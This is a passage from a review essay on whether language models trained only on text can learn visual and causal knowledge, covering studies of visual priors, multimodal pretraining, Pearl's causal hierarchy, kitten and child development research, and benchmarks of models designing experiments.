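Ratings and word lists show what a model can express in words. Researchers can also test whether text has taught a model anything useful for vision by giving it images afterwards. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, and they use the term "visual prior" for the knowledge from text that makes vision easier to learn. Earlier research found that text-only models can write programs that draw recognisable scenes, and that these drawings can help train ordinary vision systems.

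Their method has four steps:

1. Train a language model on text alone.
2. Connect it to a vision encoder, a separate network that already turns pictures into lists of numbers, and train the connection on a million captioned images.
3. Train the combined system on 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, about 2 million of them with pictures.
4. Test it on questions about pictures.

The last three steps stay the same, so differences in the final scores should come from the text used in the first step. The researchers trained 16 models on 30 billion tokens each, giving each model a different kind of text, such as computer code, literature or cookery. They then varied the mixture in further experiments.

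Text heavy in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, helped most with questions that require working something out from a picture. The same benefit on these questions appeared with three different vision encoders, so it seems to come from the language model. Scores on picture questions kept rising until reasoning-heavy text made up about three-quarters of the training data. Descriptions of how things look were also necessary, but only in small amounts. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

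Recognising what is in a picture depended on different text, and a broad sample of the web worked best, especially for objects that did not fill most of the picture. Han and colleagues suggest that varied text mentions many small details that specialised text leaves out. But perception depended more on the vision encoder and later training with pictures than on the text. When the researchers removed perception examples from that training, scores for reading text in images and answering general questions fell most.

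They conclude that the visual prior has two separate parts, one for reasoning and one for perception. Across 105 models, scores on the two kinds of perception test had a correlation of 0.37, and scores on the two kinds of reasoning test had a correlation of 0.33, while the correlations between perception and reasoning were close to zero. The correlations within each part are modest, so the division is plausible but rough. Choosing text to help vision also brought only modest gains. In a larger test with a trillion tokens of text, a model trained on a mixture chosen to help vision scored 38.6% on picture questions, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on a mixture chosen for language alone.

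The researchers also had the models explain their answers. Models whose training text was all code reasoning gave logically sound explanations 9.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for models trained on no such text, and their explanations were six times longer. The extra length may just reflect the style of the code text, and 9.5% is still low. Still, the experiment supports the idea that some of the abilities a model needs for vision aren't specifically visual. For example, a model counting the chairs in a photograph has to recognise a chair, which is hard to learn from text, but it can readily learn from text how to keep count.

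### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Han and colleagues see their results as support for a bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as neural networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on the same model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. If text and images are two shadows of one world, a powerful enough learner could work out what that world is like from either. Learning only from text would then not limit how intelligent a model could become, and would have little effect on its pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

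The main evidence comes from comparing which items a language model and an image model represent as similar. The comparison uses n captioned pictures. For each picture, A is the set of k other pictures that the image model represents as most similar to it, and B is the set of k other pictures whose captions the language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the share of pictures that the two sets have in common, |A ∩ B| / k, averaged over all n pictures. It is 1 if the sets always match, and about k/n if they overlap only by chance. Huh's group used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with k = 10 and found that stronger language models had higher scores when compared with image models.

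Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make the most damaging criticism in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles in the collection, so two models can agree just by separating vehicles from everything else. The researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one pair of models (the average share of neighbours they had in common) fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

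Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, even though a harder test would lower any score. When the researchers set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size, the agreement between text and images held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. When the researchers ranked language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not continue the upward trend.

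Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) defend part of the hypothesis in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They tested 21 language models on several collections of captioned pictures and found that the trend depends on the captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with an image model was 0.66. It fell only to 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, but to 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions. Agreement between text and image models reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their results concern the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues already accept and don't address the criticism about details.

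In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap comes from the data, so larger models won't close it. They prove that a linear map (roughly, one that only rotates, stretches or flattens the space) can translate between two sets of representations only if sums that hold in one also hold in the other. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in one set, it must in the other too. They then tested 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", using words for the language models and photographs for the image models. The right answer was among the top ten more than 75% of the time for every language model and less than 45% for every image model, which is unsurprising because a photograph can't show the relation between a country and its capital.

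These criticisms make the strong form of the hypothesis unlikely. But two representations can contain the same information but arrange it differently. A phone book sorted by street has the same entries as one sorted by name, although each entry has different neighbours. So the failure to converge doesn't prove that text lacks the details of the visual world, though it does mean that agreement on broad categories isn't evidence that text contains those details.

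### Ceiling or profile

Text as a medium doesn't strictly limit what a model can learn about how things look. Koepke and colleagues note that one could write out every pixel of a picture as text and keep all the information. A model would learn very inefficiently from such text, but the example shows that the limit comes from what people choose to write down. They leave out a lot, and rarely mention, for example, where their elbows are. Developers can fill many of these gaps by adding text. Other gaps are harder to fill because people can't put what they know into words, such as how to grip a wet glass so that it doesn't slip.

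The experiments suggest that models trained on text learn more about reasoning, categories and emotional tone than about the fine detail of scenes and the movement of bodies. They also learn more slowly than people, needing many more words.

This profile would imply a limit on intelligence only if the rest of thinking depended on something that no text can teach. Text may be unable to teach what red looks like, but the rest of thinking doesn't depend on knowing this, because people born blind can reason about colour without having seen it. Skilled movement is a better candidate, but none of these studies tested whether a model that knows little about it also reasons worse about other things.

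## Whether training on images improves a model's other abilities

Images are the obvious way to fill the gaps that text leaves, and learning from them might also help a model solve problems stated in words. Comparing a text-only model with a multimodal one usually can't settle this, because the two also differ in training text, size and computing power, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do. Any of these could explain a difference in scores.

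### Why simple comparisons mislead

In the BabyLM challenge, multimodal models have often done worse than text-only ones. Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, reproduced the problem with a limit of 100 million words of training text. Adding images lowered scores on a grammar test by about 3.8 percentage points. But captions count towards the limit, so the multimodal models were trained on 50 million words of captions in place of half the ordinary text. Transcribed conversations with children also made up 57% of the remaining half, compared with 28% of the full collection, and it contained no film subtitles or encyclopedia articles.

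For one network design, the researchers trained a control model on the same text and captions as the image model, but without the images. The text-only model scored 76.2%, the control 70.5% and the image model 72.3%. Changing the text and how the software grouped it therefore lowered the score by 5.7 points, and adding the images may have raised it by about 1.9. With only three training runs of each model, the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from −1.7 to 5.4 points. Without the control, the image model's lower score could have been wrongly attributed to the images instead of the changes to the text.

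Comparisons can also overstate how much images help. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained one model on 250 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus 75 billion multimodal tokens. On a spatial reasoning test without pictures, the text-only model scored 36.0% and the multimodal one 41.4%. But the multimodal model had received 30% more data, including extra text, and had used more computing power. The text-only model had also scored 40.3% in a test 25 billion tokens earlier, so much of the gap may depend on when training stopped.

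In a controlled comparison, both models must have the same network, train on the same text in the same order and use the same amount of computing, so that only the content of the images differs.

### Replacing the images with blanks

In October 2026, three of the same researchers and a new colleague published *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that meets these conditions. They trained six pairs of models from scratch on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens from captioned pictures and illustrated documents. One model in each pair received the images as patches, each turned into a list of numbers called an embedding. The other received the same blank embedding in place of every patch. It still read all the captions, and the blanks took up as much space as the pictures would have. The pairs ranged from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, which are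 the weights a model uses for any one token.

Both models had to predict only text, never pictures. A model's loss is its average penalty for poor predictions. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The researchers define the gap between the two models as

gap = (loss with blanks − loss with images) / loss with images.

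Suppose the loss on some captions is 2.16 with blanks and 2.00 with images. The gap is 0.16 / 2.00, or 8%. The model with images typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻²·⁰⁰, or 13.5%, and the model with blanks gives it e⁻²·¹⁶, or 11.5%.

The images had almost no effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text, where the gap averaged −0.006% and never exceeded 0.13% in either direction. On text that accompanied images, the gap grew from 3.35% at the smallest computing budget to 8.09% at the largest. It was roughly proportional to C^0.256, where C is the computing spent on multimodal data, so ten times the computing makes the gap about 1.8 times as large.

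The growing gap shows that models trained with more computing power make better use of a picture when given one. This is useful, but a caption should be easier to predict with its picture in view. To find out whether training on images also helps with tasks that have no pictures, Wu and colleagues gave both models tests that contained only text. On 15 tests of general ability, including mathematics and coding, the largest model averaged 46.3% when trained with images and 45.8% when trained with blanks.

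They also used 15 spatial tests, again entirely in words, sorted into six groups. In localization tasks, the model has to work out where objects are in a described scene, and in navigation tasks, where a route leads. In the symbolic planning task, it has to list the moves that build a tower of blocks in a given order. The table shows results for the largest pair. The last column is the average gain from images, in percentage points, over 13 rounds of testing spread across training.

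| Task group | Final score with images | Final score with blanks | Average gain during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planning | 27.6% | 21.0% | 5.2 |
| Navigation | 44.6% | 42.0% | 3.0 |
| Localization | 40.0% | 33.5% | 2.9 |
| Spatial relations | 44.0% | 41.2% | within 0.6 of zero |
| Geometry | 48.1% | 44.0% | within 0.6 of zero |
| Physical common sense | 61.2% | 57.5% | within 0.6 of zero |

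The three groups with lasting gains all require a model to keep track of an arrangement or update it step by step. One problem required stacking ten blocks. The model with images listed all 18 moves correctly in all four attempts. The model with blanks failed all four times, stopping after three blocks in its first attempt. Across all the planning problems, however, the model with images broke the rules about twice as often, usually by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. It seems to have had a better idea of the finished tower without being better at following the rules for building it.

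These gains are good evidence that images can teach something that carries over to words, but they are modest. The largest model's overall spatial score was 44.3% with images and 39.9% with blanks, while the smallest model scored 15.1% with blanks. Increasing the model's size added about 25 points without images, and images added about four more. The largest model's final score with blanks was also higher than any score the model with images had reached before its last test. Images seem to have helped the model learn faster more than they raised the level it could reach.

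The scores are noisy too. Each model was trained only once, and the planning score of the largest model with blanks jumped from 5.9% to 21.0% between the last two tests. The experiment also doesn't show that images are the best use of the space they take up. Filling that space with more text might improve spatial reasoning just as much.

### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, measured how language training affects visual ability and how image training affects language ability. The researchers first trained models on 50 billion tokens of image data and up to 200 billion tokens of language. After final training on visual questions, the models with more language did better on every kind of question, including those about everyday scenes, charts and the positions of objects.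 The researchers also trained models on 50 billion tokens of language and up to 200 billion tokens of images with text to predict. Adding the images slightly lowered the models' language scores.

This asymmetry is partly due to the tests. The visual questions are written in words, so a model that reads better has an advantage, while the language tests contain no pictures. But language data also made the models better at generating images without captions, which skill at reading questions can't explain. This suggests that some of what a model learns from text is useful for vision itself, as Han and colleagues' work on visual priors also indicated.

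The researchers attribute most of the drop in language scores to the captions, whose wording is unlike that of ordinary text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The team trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about as many multimodal tokens. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Adding video without any words left perplexity on web text the same or slightly better, while adding captioned images gave the worst result of the mixtures they tried. Captions that a model had rewritten were less like web text than the originals and did more harm.

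Tong and colleagues conclude that visual data is not what harms a model's language performance. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every multimodal model did slightly worse than the text-only one, so visual data may still do slight harm. Neither result supports the idea that training on video improves a model's language ability. In the experiments described so far, visual data has almost no effect on how well models handle ordinary text.

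Even a clear improvement in predicting text would be hard to interpret. In another experiment from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, models learned to generate images alongside text. Natural photographs worsened text perplexity by 0.08, but images of a single solid colour improved it by 0.21, more than any other kind of image. Solid-colour images contain almost no information about the world, so their benefit can't come from grounding. The researchers think that learning two kinds of data together has some general benefit, but that complex images compete with text for the network's limited capacity.

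Whether images help also depends on the learner's prior, which includes the network's design. The model that benefited from solid colours had separate feed-forward layers for text and images. These layers process each token on its own, while attention layers combine information from different tokens. When text and images shared all the layers, the same coloured squares worsened perplexity by 0.27.

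As models grow, the amount of data they need also rises faster for vision than for language. Tong and colleagues estimated how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. For dense networks, which use all their weights for every token, the ideal amount of data grew as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision, where C is the computing budget. If these trends held, the ideal ratio of visual data to text would be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. The difference between the exponents was half as large in networks that route each token to a few specialised parts. A large model might therefore gain little from images because it has seen too few of them for its size.

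Training on images doesn't even automatically transfer between visual tasks. In a further experiment with computer-drawn scenes, the researchers at Meta and Oxford removed a concept, such as yellow, from the questions about pictures but left it in the data for learning to draw. The resulting model could draw yellow objects but answered questions about them no better than a model that had never encountered yellow. With some extra training, however, it learned to answer them faster than models without the drawing experience. Those models also learned, but their average accuracy on the missing colours and shapes over 2,000 training steps was 13 to 27 points lower.

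### Adding vision late

Many developers save money by training a language model first and adding vision afterwards. A model that learns to rely on text before it sees any pictures may never make full use of them. To test this, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* varied when vision started in a trillion-token training run. Starting later brought small gains on language, which levelled off after about 600 billion tokens of pure text, but it steadily weakened most visual abilities.

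However, the models that started training on images later also trained on fewer of them. A model that trained on images from the beginning received about 500 billion visual tokens, while one that started after 800 billion tokens received only 100 billion. The decline could come from the delay, the smaller number of images, or both.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training and varied only how much text it had been trained on beforehand. The more text a model had started with, the less active its image-processing layers were and the less attention it gave to the image when describing it. The researchers call this "vision laziness". A model trained on a lot of text about kitchens can often predict that there is a kettle on the counter without using the image, so the image helps it less. These measurements support that explanation, but low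 activity doesn't prove poor vision, since a network might do the same processing with smaller numbers.

The researchers then repeated their main comparisons with larger models trained on 2 trillion tokens. Most had 13.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were active. This time, the late starter saw no images for the first 60% of training, then saw them at a higher rate, so that it saw as many in total as a model that had images from the start. The table shows the average scores of these two models, which had the same overall mix of data, with 50% language and 25% for generating images. A third model also saw images from the start, but 70% of its data was language and only 5% was for generating images.

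| Model | Language | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the start, 50% language | 52.9% | 41.4% |
| Images added late, 50% language | 51.8% | 40.7% |
| Images from the start, 70% language | 54.3% | 43.1% |

When the number of images was held equal, the delay lowered each measure by only about one point, so the steeper decline in the first experiment may have come largely from the missing images. Replacing most of the image-generation data with text helped more than starting early. It improved visual understanding even though the share of data for understanding images stayed at 25%, which fits the finding that language helps vision. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so they can't say how much the scores would vary if they retrained the same models.

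*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) similarly found that adding vision late in training did little harm to a model's language ability but brought no large benefit. The researchers pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, then continued training on a mixture that was 70% text. They tried several ways of adding vision, and each left the average text score within a point of a text-only control.

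The researchers at Meta and Oxford also tried dividing training into separate stages for language, understanding images and generating them. They tested all six orders, including ones that began with vision, and none matched the visual abilities of a model that learned everything together. Repeating some earlier data in later stages helped only a little. Starting with vision resembles how children learn, since infants see for months before they speak, but these results are weak evidence about children, who keep seeing while they learn to talk.

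### Predicting what a robot will see

Video should help most with world models, because their task is to predict how a scene will change. Tong and colleagues used recordings from robots that drove through various surroundings. Given four frames and a movement written out as numbers, the model generated the next view. To test it, the researchers gave it a picture of a goal and 120 candidate two-second routes. The model predicted the view at the end of each route, and a planning program averaged the five routes whose final views looked most like the goal. The researchers then compared this averaged route with the path the robot had taken.

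They started with 50 billion tokens of these robot recordings and added another 50 billion tokens, either of the same recordings or of other data. Adding more recordings helped, but adding ordinary video, captioned images or even plain text helped more, and video without words helped most. They found the same pattern with questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or text did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone.

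In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of robot recordings. Performance levelled off when that share reached about 1%, and they conclude that the ability to predict what a movement will do emerges mostly from general training. That is a reasonable reading, but 1% is still 2 billion tokens. As they reduced the share of robot recordings, they also partly replaced them with video clips labelled with the physical action shown, such as a person opening a door, so the model still had plenty of other examples that linked actions to their results. The predictions also covered only two seconds, and predicting a view is only one part of understanding a scene.

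This result still counts against the idea that a system needs vast experience with each new kind of movement. It is also the clearest example in these experiments of a model learning something from video that it would learn poorly from text. But Tong and colleagues compared language ability only by measuring how well the models predicted text, so we don't know whether the models trained on video also reasoned better about physical problems in words.

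### What these experiments leave open

The models are small by current standards, and the benefit of images did not grow steadily with size. In Wu and colleagues' spatial tests, training on images added 3.6 points for the model with 128 million active parameters, zero at 340 million, about 1.2 at both 590 million and 874 million, and 4.4 at 3 billion. These figures are too irregular to extrapolate to a leading model with any confidence. Larger models might have enough capacity to learn from images without learning less from text, or they might learn so much about space from text that images add little.

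Most of the experiments used still images, and those that included video usually sampled it at a low rate. Tong and colleagues took one frame per second from their general video. A glass that falls off a table reaches the floor in less than half a second, so one frame could show it on the table and the next could show it in pieces, with no frame of the fall. If much of the value of video lies in motion, these experiments underestimate that value.

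Wu and colleagues' training method also gave their models little incentive to learn most of what the images contained, because it rewarded learning a visual detail only if that detail helped predict text. A photograph of a leaning ladder contains information about balance, but a model can predict the caption "Dad painting the house" without learning any of it. Training a model to predict the image itself might teach it more. The Meta experiments did this, but most of them used a ready-made vision network that had already learned from images with captions, so even a model trained "from scratch" began with some visual knowledge.

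The tests also may not measure what vision adds. Most language benchmarks test facts and reasoning that people readily put into words, and text already teaches these well. Learning from pictures how a towel folds over a rail would not help a model answer a history question. Correct answers can also hide faulty reasoning. Wu and colleagues read the explanations behind 27 correct answers to spatial problems and found that only 13 were sound throughout. In one case, the largest model with images named the right object at the end of a route despite taking a wrong turn along the way.

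None of these models could touch anything, and none of the three main studies trained a model on sound. Even if pictures add little to a model's reasoning, other senses might add more, particularly touch, which gives direct information about weight and force that a model could only infer from a photograph. The models also learned from scenes that people had chosen to photograph or film, instead of choosing what to look at themselves. When a picture was unclear, they couldn't investigate further, for example by opening a box to see whether it was empty.

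## Whether a learner must act or can learn by watching and reading

A learner intervenes when it sets a variable itself and sees what follows. Opening a box to see whether it is empty is a small intervention. Observing means watching a variable change without interfering, and more observations can't always make up for a lack of interventions.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose that every evening you can see a lamp and a fan through a neighbour's window. The lamp is on half the time, and on 90% of evenings the fan matches it, running when the lamp is on and standing still when it is off. Two different arrangements could explain this:

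- World A: a hidden coin toss sets the lamp and also the fan, which follows the coin 90% of the time. The lamp has no effect on the fan.
- World B: a coin toss sets the lamp, and the lamp's switch sets the fan, which follows it 90% of the time.

Let X = 1 mean that the lamp is on and Y = 1 that the fan is running. In both worlds, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability that the fan is running when you see the lamp on, is 0.9. The other frequencies match too. Both are on for 45% of evenings, both are off for 45%, and only one is on for the remaining 10%. You therefore can't learn which world you are in just by watching, however long you watch.

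Now suppose you switch on the lamp yourself each evening. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, writes this as do(X = 1). In world A the coin still controls the fan, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5. In world B it is 0.9. Suppose you do this on 20 evenings and conclude that you are in world B if the fan runs on at least 15 of them, and in world A otherwise. You will be right about 98% of the time in world A and 99% in world B.

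Pearl ranks questions about imagining above questions about seeing and doing. If the lamp was off last night and the fan stood still, would the fan have run had the lamp been on? Even experiments may not settle this. In world B, the fan might copy the lamp except on a random 10% of evenings, when it does the opposite. Or it might copy the lamp on a random 80% of evenings, run regardless on 10% and stay still regardless on the other 10%. Either fan would run on 90% of evenings with the lamp forced on and 10% with it forced off. But the first fan would certainly have run last night had the lamp been on, while the second would have run with a probability of only 8/9.

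*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that in almost every causal system, complete data from one level of the hierarchy leave some questions at the next level unanswered.

This is a real ceiling, like the one for the card in the sealed envelope, but it applies only to a learner that has nothing except its observations. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about causes need assumptions beyond those for describing associations. A good prior can supply those assumptions and so replace some interventions. If you already know that nothing else influences both the lamp and the fan, and that the fan can't affect the lamp, watching is enough to show that you are in world B. Epidemiologists concluded that smoking causes lung cancer mainly by observing smokers, because they could rule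 out the other likely explanations.

### Choosing what to test

Acting also lets a learner choose its data, which can save a lot of time even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose you have 1,000 nightly copies of a document, and an error introduced one night appears in every copy since. To find the first bad copy, you can open the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. This takes about 10 checks, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so no method can reliably do better.

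If you get copies at random instead, you can't be certain until you have seen both the last good copy and the first bad one. This takes about 667 copies on average, and after ten you would still have about 170 candidates. With a million copies, you would need 20 checks if you chose which copies to look at and about 667,000 if you got them at random. You would still find the answer eventually with random copies, so choosing affects how fast you learn here, not what you can eventually learn. Choosing doesn't always make learning much faster, either. If the error were in only one copy, each check would rule out just the copy you looked at, and a clever order would gain you almost nothing.

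Someone who watches you halve the pile gets the same information you do. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who watch also learn as much as people who act. They gave 306 adults a machine that certain objects could switch on. There were four objects, so there were 16 possible sets of working objects. The machine needed either any one of the working objects or all of them, and these two possible rules brought the total to 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits.

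A third of the participants, the explorers, ran their own tests, and another third watched a replay of one explorer's tests and results. On the harder rule, where the machine needed the whole set, 69% of the explorers and 45% of the watchers identified exactly the right objects. The gap is uncertain because each group had only 51 people, but the evidence can't explain it, since both groups saw the same results. Explorers probably ran each test to answer a question they already had in mind, while watchers had to guess why somebody else had run it. The last third planned their own tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests, and only 12% of them got the objects right. Planning seems to help only when people see the results of the tests they planned.

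Language models ran the same tests in text. GPT-5 worked out both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts at the harder version, compared with 34 of the 51 human explorers. The other five models had lower success rates than people, and DeepSeek's chat model succeeded only once.

### The kittens in the carousel

The classic evidence that animals must act to learn comes from an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other around by the same amount, so both got much the same visual input. The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow side and an apparent drop. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while the ones that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

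In a follow-up in 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other, so the riders' failure can't have come from a general reluctance to move. In another follow-up, kittens rode first and then got turns at walking. They learned to stretch out their legs towards an approaching surface, but they needed more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked.

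Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had paid less attention to their surroundings. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens in both groups learned to judge depth without walking, while kittens that had as much light but nothing interesting to look at did not. Walking may have helped mainly because an animal that walks has to look where it is going. Held's experiments on people are open to similar doubts. His participants wore prisms that shifted their view to one side, and they adapted when they walked but not when somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. Later researchers, however, found some adaptation in people who did not move at all.

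### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy provides a test in humans of whether a learner must act. This inherited disease destroys the nerve cells that control muscles but leaves sensation normal, according to *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019). Without treatment, children with type 1 never sit unaided, those with type 2 sit but don't walk, and those with type 3 learn to walk.

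In healthy infants, spatial thinking tends to improve once they can move around. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) cites a study in which eight-and-a-half-month-old infants who could crawl or had used a baby walker were better at finding a hidden toy than those who had done neither. If spatial thinking required moving around, children with type 2 should struggle with such tasks.

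Rivière and his colleagues tested this with two-year-olds who had never crawled or walked because of a disease, and had never driven a powered wheelchair. Twelve of them searched for an object hidden under one of several cups after the experimenters rotated the tray 180 degrees, and they did as well as healthy children. In a harder search, where the object moved while out of sight, 14 children with the disease did better than healthy ones. Another 12 understood spatial words as well as healthy children and were better at using "in front of" and "behind". Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that these children watch more attentively and use language to get adults to move things for them. The two researchers also warn that the children's brains may develop differently.

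These children could still reach for a cup, so the results are about crawling and walking, not action in general. Children with type 1 provide a closer test of whether action in general matters. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, tested 22 of them, aged 3 to 11, by asking them to pick the missing piece of a pattern. The examiner pointed to each of the six options in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with a sound, an eyebrow or the eyes. The children's median IQ was 120, with no difference between the more and the less severely disabled. The 13 who also took a grammar test understood sentences about as well as other children of their age.

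Other results for type 1 are worse. Polido and colleagues reviewed nine studies of the disease. Three found normal cognition, three above-average performance and three impairment. The studies that found impairment included more children with type 1. Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (2026) and found that intelligence was mostly normal in types 2 and 3 but varied widely in type 1. One of those studies found below-normal cognition in 11 of 20 treated children.

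Using the hands may matter more than moving around. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 treated toddlers with type 1. Hand skills correlated with cognitive scores (0.65) and language scores (0.75), while overall motor function had no clear relationship with cognition. Handling objects could teach children to think, but the correlations could also arise because many tests for toddlers require them to handle objects, or because the protein these children lack also plays a part in brain development.

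A disease that affects the brain and tests that require movement would both lower scores, so they can explain poor results but not a median IQ of 120. The 22 children were not typical, since all of them were in stable health and had a reliable way to answer, but their results show that severe paralysis from infancy doesn't limit reasoning to a low level. The evidence doesn't rule out slower learning in some children. None of the 22 was a purely passive learner, however, because a child who gets her father to lift a cup by looking at it is intervening.

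### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data stays at the level of seeing, whatever it is trained to predict. Language models learn in roughly this way during pretraining, so the argument seems to rule out their having any real knowledge of causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data need not be observational, because it can include reports of experiments. Someone who reads "I switched the lamp on for 20 evenings, and the fan ran on ten of them" can conclude that this is world A without touching the switch.

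The internet contains many such records, including scientific papers, reports of failed recipes and programmers' accounts of tracking down bugs. But they cover only what somebody has tried and written up. To learn about a new machine or an unstudied disease, a learner has to run its own experiments or wait for others to do so. Lampinen and colleagues therefore asked whether a learner can pick up the skill of experimenting from passive data.

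The researchers built small systems of five variables, A to E, with random causal links. An expert program changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate recordings of the expert without acting itself. In every recorded system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the main influence on E. It discovered the link through its own tests and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched simpler rules based on correlations. The network still had to intervene in the new systems rather than only watch them.

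The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a written game, the model had to alter objects to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which one earned a reward. The team gave it four worked examples, which covered only two of the three qualities. It could handle the third only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

These are small, well-defined problems, and the researchers chose the examples that worked best for the model. They also expect that models trained on their own actions will usually develop more robust strategies. But the results show that passive training can produce a learner that experiments. The theorem limits what a learner can conclude from a given set of data, but it doesn't rule out learning how to collect better data.

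### How well models design experiments

More recent tests suggest that many language models reason well about experiments but design them badly. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models simulated systems whose variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on remembered facts. A model could pay to observe the system or pay more to experiment on it, and had to identify the variables that directly affect an outcome. Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater, which warms a room. Changing the thermostat changes the temperature, but to test for a direct effect you have to change the thermostat while holding the heater fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment.

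Given the results of controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. It succeeded in 9 when the experiments left the other variables free to change. In another 15 systems, where it already had the causes and only needed to measure their strength, it never ran a controlled experiment. Across all the models, 94.5% of the errors that the researchers could trace occurred because a model drew its conclusion before collecting adequate evidence.

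The models had enough opportunities to act, since the normal budget was five times what a good standard method needs. Multiplying a smaller budget by 125 raised success from 17% to 78%, mostly because the models tried more things. They still rarely ran a controlled experiment. A written five-step procedure got three models that had never run such experiments unprompted to do so, but they still did worse than stronger models.

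Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, found a similar weakness. They scored how well each method recovered the causal arrows between variables, penalizing both missed and false arrows. A classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random guessing. The researchers regard these results more as a check on the benchmark than as a judgment of language models, and neither model was among the leaders by autumn 2026. Still, the algorithm did better under the same limits on interventions, so the models' main problem was how they used their chances to act.

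### The era of experience

Practice with feedback is the obvious remedy for poor experimenting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that such practice will become the main source of progress in AI. They say that developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries that nobody has made yet. They expect future agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurable outcomes, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of a person's opinion of an answer, because someone who rates a cake recipe without baking it can only teach the model which recipes sound good.

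Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, while a program checked its work. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation limits how capable a learner can become. They don't claim that text itself imposes this limit, and AlphaProof learned by acting even though its actions and their results were all symbols. The limit on imitation is also less strict than it sounds, because a model that imitates millions of people can surpass any one of them by combining what they know.

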